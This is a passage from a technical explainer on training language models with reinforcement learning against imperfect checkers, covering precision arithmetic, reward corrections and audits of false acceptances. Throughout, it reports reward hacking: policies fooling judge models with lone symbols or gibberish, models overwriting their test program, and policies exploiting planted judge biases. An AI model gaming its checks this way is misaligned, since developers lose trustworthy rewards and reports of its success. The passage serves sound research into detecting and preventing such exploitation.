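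Testing the two judges on prepared tricks would not clearly have predicted this. Gibberish fooled the fine-tuned judge 10.6% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the original, which the policy never exploited. Lone symbols fooled the fine-tuned judge only modestly more often than the original, at 29.5% compared with 23.6%. *From Accuracy to Robustness* suggests that the policy was too weak to exploit the original judge. If so, a stronger policy might have succeeded.

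A third judge, xVerify-3B, gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, and the prepared symbols and gibberish almost never fooled it. In training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference reward. The available evidence makes it the safer choice, but that evidence comes from one training experiment. The combined checker remedies wrongly rejected answers but can introduce exploitable errors that the rule alone didn't have.

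### Raising p before training on rewards

Raising p improves precision even if the checker stays the same, because selection by reward multiplies the odds of a correct attempt, p/(1 − p), by t/f. When p is small, multiplying it by ten therefore helps about as much as dividing f by ten. With t = 1 and f = 1%, precision is 9% if p is 0.1%, 50% if p is 1%, and 92% if p is 10%.

A developer can raise p by having the policy imitate correct demonstrations, by training it on easier tasks first, or by giving it hints. In the earlier 100-step task, only about one rewarded attempt in 800 is correct. If the developer supplies the first 80 steps and f doesn't change, the policy has to complete only 20 steps, and 87% of its rewarded attempts are correct. The developer can then gradually supply fewer steps. A higher p at the start can also change which output becomes most likely during gradient training,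 as in the earlier softmax example.

This remedy has less support from experiments than from arithmetic. Prakash and Buvanesh showed in 2025 that easier graphs can get a policy started on a task it otherwise never solves, but they didn't use a checker that accepts wrong answers. The closest test is *Countdown-Code* (2026) by Khalifa and colleagues, described earlier, in which two of six primed models and two of eight others learned to overwrite their test program. According to Gupta and Joshi, the models were primed by training on demonstrations, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. The two primed models that learned to hack began within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true success collapsed. In the two unprimed models that learned to hack, true success only levelled off.

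These numbers are too small to show that demonstrations made hacking more common, but they do show that demonstrations don't reliably prevent it. They also show that a developer should not use the same faulty checker to select demonstrations. The inherited hacking disappeared when Khalifa and colleagues kept only truly successful demonstrations.

A change that raises p may also raise f. On the hardest train puzzles of Helff and colleagues, increasing GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from low to high raised true success from 8% to 44%. But the share of attempts that passed by listing names rose from zero to 24%, so precision fell from 100% to 65%. The model received no further training, but the result illustrates why a developer should measure f again after raising p. None of the ten families of remedies that Gupta and Joshi compare works by raising p. *Countdown-Code* tested demonstrations only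 against an exploitable error, not against random errors or an ordinary leaky test suite.

### Correcting the update for known error rates

A developer who knows t and f but can't improve them may be able to correct the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections that use the checker's error rates. SignBalance and the auxiliary reward of Agarwal and colleagues also change how much each attempt counts, but neither uses those rates.

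The *backward correction* replaces each reward r, which is 0 or 1, with (r − f)/(t − f). This is the Rogan–Gladen correction applied to a single attempt. The *forward correction* replaces r with r − t, so it needs only t. The table shows what each does when t = 0.8 and f = 0.1.

| Method | Rewarded attempt | Unrewarded attempt | Average for correct attempts | Average for wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
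| No correction | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Backward | 1.29 | −0.14 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.7 |

The backward correction recovers the average that a perfect checker would give, but it divides by t − f, which greatly magnifies random variation when the checker is poor. The forward correction avoids this division and trains the policy by making wrong attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for correct ones.

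In the table, correct attempts earn more than wrong ones even without a correction, and both corrections only shift or scale the rewards. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average policy-gradient update, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, and multiplying by a positive constant changes only its size. If errors are random, the uncorrected update therefore points in the right direction on average. Any benefit from the corrections has to come from other parts of training, such as small batches, limits on each update or the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

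GRPO would cancel both corrections, because it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this standardization in the corrected runs. Those runs then differ from ordinary GRPO in two ways, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. A run with uncorrected rewards and no standardization would separate the two effects, but their five main conditions don't include one.

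### Results of the corrections

In the main trial with a real checker, a fixed rule graded mathematics answers, and a small judging model reviewed a random tenth of the answers the rule rejected. These reviews, called appeals, restored the reward for some correct answers and provided an estimate of t. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rule | Rule with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
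|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the plain rule by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Appeals alone did worse than the plain rule on three of the four models, whereas reviewing every rejection helped in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. One possible reason is that reviewing only a random tenth of rejections can give identical answers different rewards.

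The estimate of t also depends on the judge's accuracy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 attempts are correct and the rule accepts 90 of them and no wrong ones, so the true t is 90%. If a judge reviews every rejection, recovers the ten missed answers and also accepts 5% of the 900 wrong ones, it appears to have found 55 missed answers. The estimated t is then 90/145, or 62%. The error is largest on hard tasks, which have the most wrong attempts.

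Cai and colleagues also introduced checker errors that depended on an answer's format. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers, 95% of correct answers in low-risk formats and 55% of correct answers in high-risk formats. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 17.6 without a correction, 31.2 with the backward correction and 31.9 with the forward one. The uncorrected run scored below the untrained model's 20.3, although J was positive for both types of format. The theory of random errors doesn't predict this decline, so the lack of standardization may account for part of the corrected runs' advantage.

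These planted errors were persistent only in the sense that the same text on the same problem always got the same verdict. A slight rewording could change the verdict, so no simple habit would reliably earn the policy reward for wrong answers. The trial therefore doesn't test the corrections against errors that a policy could learn to exploit.

### Why the corrections need uniform errors

The proofs require that the chance of reward depend only on whether an attempt is correct. The three-output example violates this condition, because one wrong answer always passes and another always fails. With the example's starting values of t = 1 and f = 0.22, the backward correction gives the failing answer a reward of about −0.29 and both passing answers exactly 1. The average over wrong attempts is zero, as intended, but the wrong answer that passes still earns as much as the correct one.

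A correction based only on t, f and the reward cannot distinguish those two answers. Cai and colleagues show that the remaining bias depends on how strongly the checker's verdicts vary with features that training can change. For such cases, they recommend making the checker harder to fool or modelling how its errors vary between attempts.

A wrong answer key creates the same problem between questions. On questions where the key is wrong, the checker rejects the correct answer, so t is 0 and J is negative, even if the average J is positive. A correction that uses one average error rate can't reverse the sign of the update on only those questions. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang tried the forward correction on wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes, and that it failed even with the true error rates.

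### Auditing f during training

A developer needs a rough estimate of f to choose among these remedies. The simplest audit is to count how many of n wrong attempts the checker accepts. The chance that it accepts none is (1 − f)^n. If it does accept none, setting this chance equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on f of about 3/n with 95% confidence. One false acceptance raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

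The audit must sample attempts without regard to the checker's verdict, because a sample of rejected attempts contains no false acceptances by definition. The sample size depends on how often the policy succeeds. The table shows how many wrong attempts would be enough to establish a precision of at least 90% when t = 1, if the checker rejected all of them.

| True-path probability (p) | Highest acceptable f | Wrong attempts needed |
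|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 27 |
| 10% | 1.2% | about 240 |
| 1% | 0.11% | about 2,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.011% | about 27,000 |

These numbers hold only if the attempts are independent, and several attempts at the same question usually aren't. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which checker failures had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight attempts, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. With that correlation, 300 attempts in groups of eight would be equivalent to about 64 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 1% to 4.7%. Sampling one attempt from each of 300 questions avoids this problem.

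The attempts must also come from the current policy, because f changes as the policy does. Suppose that one wrong attempt in 10,000 contains a symbol that always makes the checker accept it. An audit of 300 attempts would miss the symbol 97% of the time. The conclusion that f is below 1% would be correct at the time, but training could later make the symbol common and bring f close to 100%.

Auditing the judge once, before training, is not enough. *From Accuracy to Robustness* sampled 1,000 training questions at every checkpoint and compared the fine-tuned judge's rewards with GPT-4o's verdicts. The two diverged after about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, 400 on another set of mathematics problems and 200 on general science questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of planted judge biases in which policies began to exploit the biases after 68 to 478 steps, so an audit every 500 steps could miss the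 whole change.

Repeated audits need larger samples. If a developer runs 20 audits at 95% confidence each and f is always exactly at the limit, about one bound should be wrong on average. Keeping 95% confidence across all 20 audits raises each bound from about 3/n to 6/n, so each audit needs twice as many attempts to reach the same bound.

The reference can also fail. GPT-4o agreed closely with people on 1,000 ordinary answers, but in the attacks on judges described earlier, it sometimes accepted trivial responses such as a single symbol. If the reference and the checker accept the same trick, the audit will miss those errors, for the same reason that stacked checks with shared errors don't lower f. People should therefore read at least some of the accepted attempts.

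Searching a checker for faults can find wrong outputs that it accepts but that are too rare to appear in a random sample. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes *fuzzing* checkers for programs and tool calls before training, which means feeding them many artificial outputs to see which wrong ones they accept. Fuzzing can expose a checker that runs only the visible tests, for example, even if the policy has never exploited that fault. It doesn't estimate f, because the frequencies of the artificial outputs don't match those of the policy's own mistakes, so a developer would still need to sample the policy's attempts during training.
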